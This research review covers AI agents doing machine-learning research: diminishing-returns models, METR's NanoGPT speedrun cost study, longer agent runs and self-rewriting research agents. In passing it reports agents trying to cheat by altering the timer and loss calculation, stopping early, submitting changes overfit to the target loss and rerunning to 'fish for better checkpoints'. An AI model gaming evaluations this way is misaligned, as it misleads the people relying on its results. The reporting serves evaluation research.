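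| Total budget | Left if agents do everything | Left if people do everything | Left with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 90% | 62% |
| 0.26 | 44% | 77% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 61% | 35% |
| 1 | 40% | 37% | 21% |
| 2 | 40% | 14% | 8% |

Agents working alone do better overall than people working alone up to a budget of about 0.92. A manager who waited until that point to switch from agents to people would therefore switch far too late.

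With a budget of 1 and agents going first, agents receive 26% of the money and find 71% of the improvements that the team makes. In a follow-up note, *Expenditure on Agents* (2026), Cunningham concludes more generally that an agent's share of spending can greatly understate its share of the value. But people would have found some of those improvements anyway. If the team spent the same 0.74 units on people and had no agents, 48% of the available improvements would remain undiscovered, compared with 21% with agents.

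These percentages refer to the number of improvements, not to gains in efficiency. To connect the model with the Jones equation, Cunningham and Shetty make efficiency proportional to [ln(1/share remaining)]^(1/β). Human work then produces the usual Jones growth with no upper limit, but agents working alone can never exceed the efficiency that people would reach with 0.92 units of spending.

### Why running an agent twice does not double the gain

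In this example, the first 0.26 units of agent spending yield 56% of all improvements. Another 0.26 units yield only 4% more, and no number of further runs can find the remaining 40%.

People could also reduce the remaining share to 44%, using 0.81 units, but 27% of the original improvements would then remain within an agent's reach, compared with 4% after the agent's work. A new agent could therefore improve the algorithm much more after people had worked on it than after another agent had, even though the algorithm is equally good in both cases. The Jones equation can't represent this difference because it describes the state of research with a single number.

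Cunningham and Shetty estimated that, as of March 2026, agents could advance a well-studied algorithm by about as much as a week of professional work would, though elsewhere in the note they say about a month. They argue that under either estimate, a second run would not add the same amount.

Cunningham writes in his follow-up that agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. If so, a sharp boundary at λ is a reasonable simplification. But he presents this claim about agents as a broad impression, and returns would fall less abruptly if the boundary were more gradual.

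### Whether the stock of ideas is fixed

A search can run out of useful ideas of one kind. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* made large gains with its first six hypotheses. Most of the next seven also helped, but only a little. Few of the next 29 helped, and those that did gained fractions of a point. The agent kept proposing changes to the model's configuration and did not recognise that it needed a different kind of hypothesis. It seems to have used up most of the useful configuration changes, but not other kinds of improvement.

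A new kind of idea can make further gains possible. Erdil and colleagues show that the efficiency of the chess engine Stockfish jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. An estimate of the remaining gains based on earlier versions would have been too low.

An agent's own history also causes some plateaus. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, let agents work on a programming-contest problem until their progress stalled. They then allowed each agent 30 more proposals, either in the same session or after a fresh start with only the best solution so far. A single agent gained 1.6% by continuing and 4.5% after a fresh start, which cost about half as much. For a team of four agents that could see one another's solutions, the gains were 1.4% and 9.2%.

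The agents' sessions show that they stalled because they reasoned less and made smaller edits as their histories grew. By the time a single agent had spent four dollars, it was changing only a few lines at a time.

The agents had therefore stopped before finding every improvement they could. There were only three trials of each setup, and the team's gains varied widely, but fresh starts also helped on the three other tasks. Restarts had diminishing returns too, with three successive restarts of the team on the contest problem raising its average score by 11.2%, 4.8% and 1.7%.

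### Whether searches are independent

Real agents often repeat themselves, but the sampling model assumes that each idea is an independent draw, and the apple-picking model assumes that finding one improvement doesn't affect the chance of finding another. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that agents begin with diverse ideas but later turn to searching exhaustively over training settings and combining existing models. A hundred such attempts may contain far fewer than a hundred distinct ideas, so returns would fall faster than one would expect from the number of trials.

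Search can also do better than independent sampling, because earlier results show where to look next. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, distinguishes three kinds of problem:

- In a random landscape, one design's result gives no information about any other, so intelligence is useful only for keeping track of what has already failed.
- In a rugged landscape, a result helps to predict only similar designs, and simple extrapolation is enough.
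- In a regular landscape, deeper patterns link distant designs, so a more intelligent researcher can make better predictions from the same experiments.

Machine learning clearly has some structure. If search were purely random, Cunningham points out, a caveman would be as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It is unclear how much of that structure people have yet to notice, and this determines how much a more intelligent system could gain from the same experiments.

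### Ideas that open up new ideas

One discovery can make others possible. Cunningham and Shetty describe a human contribution to the NanoGPT speedrun that cut training time by 8% by adding connections between the network's early and late layers. Later records built on it. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the new opportunities that human discoveries create for agents.

*Innovation as a search process* models a case in which each breakthrough also raises the quality of the ideas that researchers sample next, in proportion to the new best. The chance of another breakthrough then stays constant, and so does percentage growth, which means β is 0 in the Jones equation. A measured β is therefore the net result of old ideas running out and new ones opening up.

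Jones studies another way ideas multiply, through combination. If researchers can include or leave out each of N ingredients, they have 2^N possible recipes, and each new ingredient doubles the number. If recipe quality has an exponential tail, the best recipe improves by about 0.69 units per ingredient, without slowing down. Jones points out that Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of valuable ideas, whereas the combination model predicts a rising one. Counts of patents and academic publications have risen substantially, which favours the combination model, although these counts are only a rough measure of valuable ideas.

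But researchers get this steady gain only if they evaluate all the combinations. Twenty possible changes to a training script give about a million combinations, and testing each one once at 1.4 GPU-hours per run would take about 1.5 million GPU-hours. Combining changes therefore helps most when researchers can predict which combinations are worth testing.

### When experiments cost more than thinking

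Cunningham and Shetty treat progress as the result of thinking alone, though they say that scarce computing power may also limit it. They could include the cost of experiments in their rates, but this would remove much of the agents' price advantage. In Pakhomov and colleagues' optimiser example, almost all the money went on GPUs, so cheaper thinking would hardly have changed the total cost.

If the cost of experiments lowers the agent's rate from 10 to 2, while its reach stays at 0.6 and the human rate at 1, the team should switch back to people after spending 0.20 units on the agent. By then the agent has found only 20% of all improvements, instead of 56%. The team shouldn't use the agent at all if its rate is below 1.67. Agents should therefore do best on problems with cheap tests, such as finding better prompts, and worse on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language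 model. Cunningham and Shetty expect the same pattern.

### What a more capable model changes

A new model may work faster, reach further or both. In the original example, 44% of the improvements remain when the first agent stops. An agent that is twice as fast but has the same reach should spend another 0.04 units, which would reduce the remaining share only to 42%. An agent with the original speed and a reach of 0.8 should spend 0.24 units, which would reduce it to 22%. People would need 0.69 units to go from 44% to 22%.

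Each extension of reach thus brings a burst of progress, after which further gains depend on people again. The size of the burst depends on how many improvements are within the new reach but were beyond the old one, and nobody can count these in advance. Frequent releases could make the bursts look like steady growth.

A plateau with one model is therefore weak evidence about the next. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends repeating failed tests on each new model. It notes that progress has so far continued past every predicted plateau, though it doesn't rule out a future plateau.

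As the agent's reach approaches 1, the amount worth spending on agents grows without limit. Once agents can find everything that people can, and do so more cheaply, it is never worth switching spending back to people. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how much the discoveries of each generation of agents extend the reach of the next.

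## Measured returns when people and agents keep experimenting

If agents can find only some of the improvements that people can, they should lead on small budgets and fall behind on large ones. Agents from 2024 showed this pattern on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the same year. In July 2026, METR tested newer agents on a training script that people had been speeding up for almost two years, and estimated the dollar cost of each further improvement for people and for agents.

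### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a small language model with 124 million weights as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on web text it has not trained on. Contestants may change the model's design, the optimiser, the training settings and the low-level code, and each new record becomes the starting point for the next. Training took about 45 minutes when the contest began in May 2024. By April 2026, after 82 records, it took less than two minutes.

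The best-known product of the contest is Muon, an optimiser that cut training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. METR (2026) notes that developers have since used it outside the contest to train much larger models, such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

### The expenditure horizon

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers make equal progress on the same problem. Suppose people gain 1% for every $2,500, while an agent gains 1.32% early on and then stalls. People must spend 1.32 × $2,500 = $3,300 to match that gain, so this is the agent's horizon.

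The horizon exists only while the agent's returns fall faster than people's, so that people eventually overtake it. As in the apple-picking model, a team should switch from agents to people well before the horizon.

### What each 1% cost people

METR interviewed two contributors who together hold 25 of the 82 records, and asked for details of six. They recalled spending 142 hours on those six, which together cut training time by 9.8%. That is about 14 hours per 1% reduction. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours spent on every record from the code and the surrounding discussion. Its estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors' figures, so METR multiplied its estimates for all the records by 1.58 to match the interviews. This gives about 16 hours per 1% reduction. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

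From record 19, set in January 2025, contestants cut training time by another 57%, equivalent to about 84 successive cuts of 1%. No single contribution cut it by more than 8%. The cost of each 1% cut stayed roughly flat while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

Efficiency doubled over that stretch while the cost of each 1% gain stayed nearly constant, so β in the Jones equation was close to 0. If β had been 1, that cost would have doubled.

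METR found this surprising, which makes sense if good ideas run out. The two contributors said that ideas were getting scarcer, but that their tools and intuition were improving at the same time. The two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

The flat stretch also follows a steep rise in cost. Before record 19, each 1% improvement cost only about $200. METR attributes this mainly to the early records' use of techniques that other researchers had already developed, because the total doesn't include those researchers' work. The AI model estimates that a change borrowed from earlier work takes about two hours per 1% improvement, and an original one about eight times as long.

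### How weak the human estimates are

Across the six records in the interviews, the time per 1% gain ranges from under 4 hours, for a record that took 5 hours and gained 1.3%, to more than 50, for one that took 16 hours and gained 0.3%. One contributor also mentioned about 500 hours of background thinking and chatting over the year, which METR did not count. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each. The two contributors reported an average of 24 hours per record, so counting the background hours would more than double his time per record.

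People who tried but never set a record are also missing. Their absence may matter less, because ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speedup.

The evidence that the effort per record stayed flat is even weaker than the evidence for how much effort each record took. The AI model's estimates show no upward trend, but they agree poorly with contributors' recollections. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours and the model estimated about seven. If the model mistakes hard records for easy ones, it could also miss a gradual rise in difficulty. METR calls its conclusion very weak and doubts that the effort would stay flat over a wider range. The data are evidence against a steep rise, but they can hardly distinguish a β of 0 from a β of 0.3, which would have raised the effort per record by only 23%.

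### What $10,000 of agent work bought

METR tested six models as agents, with one run each, starting from record 78, which was set in March 2026 and has a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own inference and on GPUs. It had four servers with eight H100s each, so it could run many experiments at once. The software running the agents prompted them to continue, because agents often declare themselves finished early. METR also prevented the agents from changing the timer and the loss calculation, after agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task.

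The agents were supposed to try ideas with a few runs and confirm the promising ones with eight. Even so, keeping the best of many noisy scores inflated their apparent progress. METR therefore took every solution reported as an improvement, along with the three best solutions for every $500 spent, and re-ran each at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared entirely, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

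The two best, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. People typically gain that much from one or two records.

A horizon depends heavily on assumptions about people, so METR recalculated these two using a lower and a higher human cost for a 1% gain. People and the agent have made equal progress at the horizon, so dividing the horizon by the human cost of a 1% gain also gives the agent's percentage gain at that budget.

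| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Opus 4.8 gained about 1.3% with its first $3,300 and only about 0.1 percentage points more with the rest of its money. The $14,400 is what people would have to spend to match its final result, not what the agent spent. GPT-5.5 gained 0.9% with its first $2,300 and almost nothing afterwards. If people really can keep buying 1% gains at a steady price, these agents ran into diminishing returns much sooner than people did.

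Experiments took up 70–90% of the spending in most runs, and METR thinks many of them were unnecessary, which explains part of the cost. But an agent that skipped them would mostly reach the same plateau for less money. The two human contributors spent $3,000–4,000 each on GPUs for all 25 of their records, so together they spent about as much as one agent may have spent on experiments in a single run. One of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

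### Which gains were worth keeping

The speedrun's maintainer, who decides which changes enter the official script, reviewed ten changes from the two best agents and judged that seven could go in. Those seven account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, which leaves gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%.

The maintainer rejected one change because it had no effect, and two because they depended too closely on the exact target loss. One of those two stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target, and the other stopped updating part of the model when the loss came within about 0.001 of it.

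The best accepted changes were real engineering. GPT-5.5 studied the timings in its training logs and rewrote the code that feeds data to the GPUs. Opus 4.8 gave a larger share of training to the final stage, which uses longer stretches of text, so the run reached the target about 60 steps earlier. But the maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly permutations of a few settings.

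Starting from record 78 may have put the agents at a disadvantage, since that record already included some improvements found by AI. Earlier runs started from a much older record, which helped the agents too much because the models had memorized later records from their training data. METR set those runs aside and found no sign that any model had memorized the records after number 78.

### Longer runs with newer models

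Agents' abilities in this contest have changed quickly. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* reported that agents struggled to reproduce known records even with detailed hints. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect published a much larger set of runs, with 153 attempts by 18 models, in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*.

These runs used a different track of the speedrun, in which contestants change only the optimiser and related settings to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. Agents had eight H200 GPUs, no internet access and a starting script that reached the target in 3,290 steps. To claim a record, an agent had to run its script eight times and get an average loss far enough below the target that luck alone would produce it about once in a thousand tries.

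The results table in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* also gives the number of experiments each agent ran. The last two columns here are calculated from that table's scores after 24 hours and at the end of each model's best run.

| Model | Length of run (days) | Experiments | Steps saved on day one | Steps saved per day afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 8.7 | 811 | 280 | 37 |
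| Opus 5 | 2.9 | 292 | 245 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.1 | 713 | 155 | 39 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.0 | 427 | 110 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 | 963 | 130 | 23 |

All five slowed down after the first day. After its first 24 hours, Fable 5 needed more than a week to save the same number of steps again. It still finished at 2,726 steps, 82% of the way from the starting script to the latest human claim of 2,600.

The table probably exaggerates the slowdown. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and extended the one that was ahead after 24 hours, if it looked promising. Runs chosen this way tend to have had lucky first days.

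More experiments did not reliably bring more progress. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than three times as many experiments as Opus 5 but saved a third fewer steps. Prime Intellect ranked the models in nearly the same order whether it compared them at equal numbers of experiments or at equal hours.

Most models found similar ideas, but the better ones got more out of testing them. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas after changing the rest of the script. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. One such late retest saved 31 steps, so the value of an experiment doesn't always fall as a search goes on.

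Some agents also got more information from each experiment. Comparing two scripts is much less noisy when both are trained from the same random seed, which Prime Intellect had deliberately not told the agents. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent worked this out and could then detect smaller gains with the same amount of compute.

The improvement between model generations looks large when compared with an earlier attempt. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in the spring, using 14,000 GPU-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990 at or shortly before the start of their last push.

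The two agents could read other contestants' submissions and relied on them heavily. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. Staff also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the work.

Fable 5, working alone, later got further with 811 experiments. The two counts may not be comparable, since one experiment can include several training runs. Fable 5 may also have learned newer methods during its training. None of the August runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

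### Searches outside the speedrun

Karpathy's autoresearch agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept roughly 20, which together made training 11% faster. It therefore kept about 3% of the changes it tried, with an average gain of about half a percent each. It is unclear from these totals whether later improvements took longer to find than earlier ones. The 11% total is much larger than METR's 1 to 1.5%, but dozens of contestants had already worked on METR's starting script. The agent worked on only one script, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks.

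An agent can fail to find any improvement when its starting point is already heavily optimised. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, agents tried to speed up the training of an image classifier. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the best known solution, which takes 1.98 seconds, so the testers gave them a 2.59-second solution that was easier to improve.

In October 2026, Epoch AI set a harder task, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. The baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method that neither agent had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

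On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and at equal training time the figure was 15%. The method also seems to be an adaptation of older ones that Sol knew. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

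Fable 5 had up to about 1,700 GPU-hours in its long speedrun attempt. It had almost twice as much computing power for Epoch AI's task but achieved far less. In the speedrun, it could combine existing methods and test each one quickly. Epoch AI's task required an idea that was new to the agent, which the spring speedrun agents had also failed to produce.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the human paper but still fell short of its result, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. The test compares agents with only one human method, so it can't show how they would do on other research problems. A final score also can't show whether the agents learned less from the last thousand GPU-hours than from the first thousand.

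### An agent that rewrites its own search

An agent might escape diminishing returns by improving the way it does research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly rewrite the code of another. The rewrites changed how the second agent searched, what it remembered and how it checked its results, but not its language model. Each new version worked on the same set of research tasks with the same budget, and a rewrite was kept only if it raised the score on hidden data.

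In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Its score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that engineers had developed over two years. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of improvement by itself. These three runs accepted 4.3 on average, and a loop that keeps the best-scoring candidate so far would accept about four out of 100 even if all the candidates were equally good and their scores differed only by noise. Four benchmarks that were not used to select rewrites provide better evidence.

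| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The gains carried over to all four, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the tasks used for selection. But on three of the four, essentially all of the improvement came by step 47, and only the programming contests clearly improved after that.

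One change deals directly with plateaus. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far. The step-85 agent chooses among five general strategies, and every five steps it tries to improve the best solution with a different strategy. It also gives the model a short summary of past attempts instead of the full history, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left more of the budget for experiments.

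Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an improved agent is also better at making further improvements. They had the step-47 agent do the rewriting and compared it with the human-built agent, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final scores were almost equal, at 0.780 and 0.782. The step-47 agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built agent, but the runs varied too much to show that it was faster, and a decisive test would have cost too much. The experiment shows that an agent can find useful changes to its own research procedure, but not whether those changes make further ones easier to find.

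### From dollars and hours to experiments

Within a single agent's search, later dollars and hours usually produced less improvement than earlier ones. This is clearest in METR's two best runs and Prime Intellect's long runs. The number of experiments per dollar or hour varies, so this pattern doesn't show that later experiments were less informative.

An agent can test a bold idea with one run but may need eight to confirm a small gain, so its progress per dollar falls partly because each idea costs more to test. Measurements of people's progress can be distorted in the opposite direction. One of METR's interviewees built a platform for running experiments faster. If contributors ran more experiments per hour over time, each experiment could have brought less improvement while the hours needed for each 1% improvement stayed the same. METR's β of about zero therefore describes returns to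 human time, not returns per experiment.

Autoresearch gained about 0.016% per change tried, and GPT-5.5 gained about 0.0015% per variant in METR's test. These are rough averages, calculated by dividing gains by attempts, so they don't show how returns changed during either search. The tenfold difference reflects the two starting scripts as well as the two agents.

All of these curves also measure improvement, not information. One speedrun contributor worked through about 30 ideas in roughly three days. Most failed, and the one that worked made training 3.1% faster. The failures don't appear on a progress curve, even if they helped the contributor decide what to try next. Prime Intellect has published its agents' notes and a record of every run, so other researchers could count the experiments between improvements and check which failed tests the agents later used.

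## Running experiments in parallel or in sequence

METR gave each speedrun agent four GPU servers, enough to run many experiments at once. Running experiments in parallel saves time, but an experiment can't use the results of others that are still running when it starts. An agent may therefore learn less from a thousand experiments started together than from a thousand run one after another.

### Finding a threshold

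Suppose an engineer has 1,000 learning rates, ordered from lowest to highest. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's weights, and training fails if the rate is too high. The engineer knows that the highest rate fails and wants to find the lowest rate that fails, testing one rate per training run.

If the tests run in sequence, each can halve the remaining range, and ten are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If they all have to start at once, the engineer needs 999. Without a test at rate 400, for example, the engineer couldn't tell whether failures begin at 400 or 401.

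Two rounds require at most 62 tests, which is much closer to ten than to 999. In the first round, 31 evenly spaced tests divide the rates into 32 groups of at most 32. The second round needs at most 31 more tests, all within the group that contains the threshold. The table assumes that each run takes two hours.

| Rounds | Tests | Most runs at once | Hours | Bits per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 | 2 | 0.01 |
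| 2 | 62 | 31 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 27 | 9 | 6 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 | 10 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 1.00 |

Some problems need no more tests in parallel than in sequence. The engineer with sixteen possible causes of a crash could have run all four tests at the same time. The engineer would number the settings from 0 to 15 in binary and, in each test, switch off the settings with a 1 in a different one of the four digits. The four results would then give the number of the faulty setting. This works because the engineer can switch off any combination of settings in one test, whereas each training run in the threshold problem tries only one learning rate.

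### How few rounds are enough

Mathematicians use bandit problems to study learning in a limited number of rounds. In a bandit problem, a player has T trials and several options with unknown average payoffs. Regret is the total payoff lost compared with choosing the best option every time. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) studies the case where the player sees results only at the end of each of M rounds. In each round before the last, its method tries all remaining options equally often, then drops those clearly worse than the leader. In the last round, it uses only the best-performing option.

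In the worst case, regret then grows in proportion to T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))), apart from logarithmic factors. For 1,000 trials, this term is 1,000 with one round, 100 with two, 52 with three and 40 with four, compared with 32 when the player sees each result before the next trial. Gao and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better with the same number of rounds, even if it chooses each round's length as it goes.

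More rounds help when the best option leads by a clear margin, but *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) proves that beyond a certain multiple of log T rounds, adding more reduces regret by at most a constant factor.

Similar results hold for Bayesian optimisation, which uses past results to predict how well untested settings will work and how uncertain each prediction is. For very smooth problems, *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches* (2021) finds the same powers of T as in the bandit case. In *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Takeno and Iwazaki (2026) study a search that always lacks its latest Q results because those experiments are still running. Earlier proofs multiplied regret by a factor that grew with Q, but theirs only adds a term. For very smooth problems, regret is then roughly Q + √T, again ignoring logarithms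 and constants. The missing results therefore matter little once T is well above Q², which is about 900 experiments when 30 results are missing and about a million when 1,000 are.

These theorems probably understate the value of running research experiments in sequence, because they fix the list of options, or the range of settings, in advance. In research, a result can suggest an experiment that nobody had on the list. The theorems also assume that each failed trial is a loss in itself. A team that cares only about the best method at the end could find it in one round, but it would use most of its compute on poor candidates.

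### Parallel agents in practice

The makers of SkyPilot, a tool for launching computing jobs, gave Karpathy's autoresearch program 16 GPUs instead of one. In eight hours, an agent submitted about 910 five-minute experiments, and roughly 700 gave valid results. They report that the agent reached its best result nine times faster than an agent with one GPU would have. But the one-GPU time comes from a simulation, and nine is also the ratio of the two setups' experiments per hour, 90 to 10. The comparison therefore appears to assume, rather than show, that an agent working in sequence would need as many experiments.

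The agent searched differently with more GPUs. It tested six model widths in one wave and saw the trend immediately, whereas an agent with one GPU might have tried a single width and moved on. But one GPU could have run the same six tests in half an hour. Any parallel plan can run in sequence, just more slowly, so if agents find more with parallel runs, they are searching badly when they work in sequence.

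*AIRA_2* (2026) compared eight GPUs with one at equal GPU-hours. The eight-GPU agent started slightly behind but later did better, apparently because its broader search got stuck less often. It did better only when it built on results from all eight GPUs, not when it made independent attempts and kept the best.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found that three workers with a coordinator improved a training script faster than a single agent, whose progress soon levelled off. However, the main comparison measures progress per round, and the group could train up to four candidates per round while the single agent trained one. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that a tool for launching parallel runs made agents' results worse because the agents spent their time debugging coordination failures. One agent scored zero on all eleven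 repeats of a task.

### Duplicated effort

Parallel researchers may also repeat one another's work. Suppose there are 100 equally promising ideas and each researcher tests one at random. Ten researchers would test 9.6 different ideas on average, 100 would test 63, and 1,000 would test practically all of them. With a shared list, 100 researchers could test all 100 ideas.

Economists represent this loss by raising research input in the Jones equation to a power below one:

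growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ measures how well research works in parallel, not the agent's reach in the apple-picking model. Forethought uses a λ of 0.6 in its model of accelerating software progress, so ten times the research input makes progress about four times as fast. If the difficulty of further progress stayed the same, ten teams would achieve in one year about what one team achieves in four, and one team working for ten years would achieve about 2.5 times as much as the ten teams did in one year.

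Forethought says it knows of no good evidence for the value of λ. A thousandfold increase in research input would make progress 8 times faster if λ is 0.3, 63 times faster if it is 0.6 and 500 times faster if it is 0.9. λ also need not stay constant. In the example with 100 ideas, going from 10 to 100 researchers multiplies the number of ideas tested by 6.6, but going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by only 1.6.

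### Whether copies of an AI duplicate less

Copies of an AI model have some advantages over a growing human workforce. The thousandth copy is as skilled as the first, and every copy can read a complete record of what the others have tried. Karpathy wrote that agents should emulate a research community rather than a single PhD student (Fortune, 2026). In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), two different models shared their files, and a filter removed near-identical proposals before they were run on a GPU.

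But copies also tend to propose similar ideas, and using different models only partly helps. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asked models for new hypotheses that would extend published papers. On a set of materials-science papers, ten hypotheses from one model were about as varied as 2.9 completely different ones. Using ten different models raised this to only 3.6. The measure is based on text similarity, so it could rate two hypotheses as similar even if they would lead to different experiments.

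A filter for repeated proposals wouldn't stop the pool of ideas from narrowing. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that each idea can look new on its own while the pool narrows, which only a measure of the whole pool can detect. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) distinguishes variety in an agent's code from variety in the algorithms behind it.

Shared memory should therefore reduce repeated experiments, but it can't supply ideas that none of the copies would think of. It may even narrow the search if every copy follows the current leader. In the programming-contest test by Tan and colleagues, a team of four agents that could see one another's solutions gained much more from starting over than from continuing. Copies may well have a higher λ than people while there are many known ideas to test, and a lower λ once those ideas have been tested.

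### Where the time in a cycle goes

A researcher who needs one experiment's result to plan the next has to wait for it, however many other experiments run at the same time. *Pseudocode for the model*, a set of working notes for a simulation of AI progress, divides an experiment into experiment design, software design, programming, running and analysis. More capable AI speeds up every part except running, although better monitoring can shorten that too.

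Suppose an experiment cycle takes ten hours: one for design, two for coding, six for running the experiment and one for analysis. If AI made the design, coding and analysis instantaneous, the cycle would still take six hours, so it would be only about 1.67 times faster (10 ÷ 6).

The share of each research cycle spent running experiments varies widely. In autoresearch, as SkyPilot describes it, training takes five minutes of a six-minute cycle, so even instant thinking would make the cycle only 1.2 times faster. *AgentJet* (2026) reports that a single reinforcement learning experiment, in which a model learns by trial and error, often takes over ten hours and sometimes several days.

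### Overlapping, stopping and shortening runs

Researchers can start new experiments while others run, and the simulation allows each team three runs at a time. In the ten-hour example, people can start an experiment every four hours, because their own part takes that long. Infinitely fast workers could start one every two hours. But a chain of ten experiments, each depending on the last, would still take them 60 hours, compared with 100 for people. Researchers who overlap experiments also have to choose some before the latest results are in, so some runs will turn out to be pointless.

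Early stopping frees GPUs for other ideas. If runs take ten hours and a team stops the worst 80% after three hours, the average run takes 4.4 hours and the same GPUs can test 2.3 times as many ideas. But the team will lose any good method that starts slowly. The successful runs, which later experiments usually build on, still take ten hours.

Some failures can be avoided before a long run begins. *AutoRL* (2026) reviews proposals with checks that need no GPU, and its agents then monitor training for problems. It also describes another system, ImproveAnyTask, which first tests its code in a short run on a small data sample. Such checks are more reliable at catching broken code than bad ideas.

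Making every run shorter can change which method performs best. SkyPilot's agent had two kinds of GPU, and one completed about 9% more training steps in the fixed five minutes. A lower final learning rate sometimes gave better results on the slower GPUs but consistently gave worse ones on the faster GPUs. Spreading a run over more GPUs avoids this problem, but it leaves fewer GPUs for other experiments, and the GPUs sharing the run spend more of their time exchanging data.

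### Training time as a bottleneck

Better methods speed up automated researchers only once those methods are built into the models doing the research, which may require training a new model from scratch. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that training a leading model takes about three months. It argues that retraining would slow an acceleration in software progress but not stop it, because developers can use efficiency gains to shorten training.

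Suppose that without retraining, software efficiency must double five times before progress becomes twice as fast. With retraining, training must also take half as long, or it will delay the other work. One more doubling of efficiency achieves this if developers use it to train an equally capable model with half the computation, so the total rises from five doublings to six. Retraining has a larger proportional effect if progress would otherwise accelerate so rapidly that one doubling was enough, because the total then rises to two.

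Forethought also built a toy model that gives much longer delays. The table shows how many months pass in the model before software efficiency becomes infinite. That can't happen in reality, but the times are useful for comparison.

| Doublings before progress is twice as fast | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
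| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The delays are longer because the toy model starts with software already improving about ten times faster than in 2025, while the first training run is still long. If automation arrives gradually, companies will have had time and reason to shorten training beforehand.

In Forethought's later model of accelerating progress, adjusting for retraining hardly changed the results. The estimated chance of fitting at least ten years of AI progress into one year was 17% without the adjustment and 19% with it. This is only weak evidence that training time is harmless, because the starting speed already allowed for retraining in both versions, and the adjustment also softens the slowdown in cases where progress is slowing.

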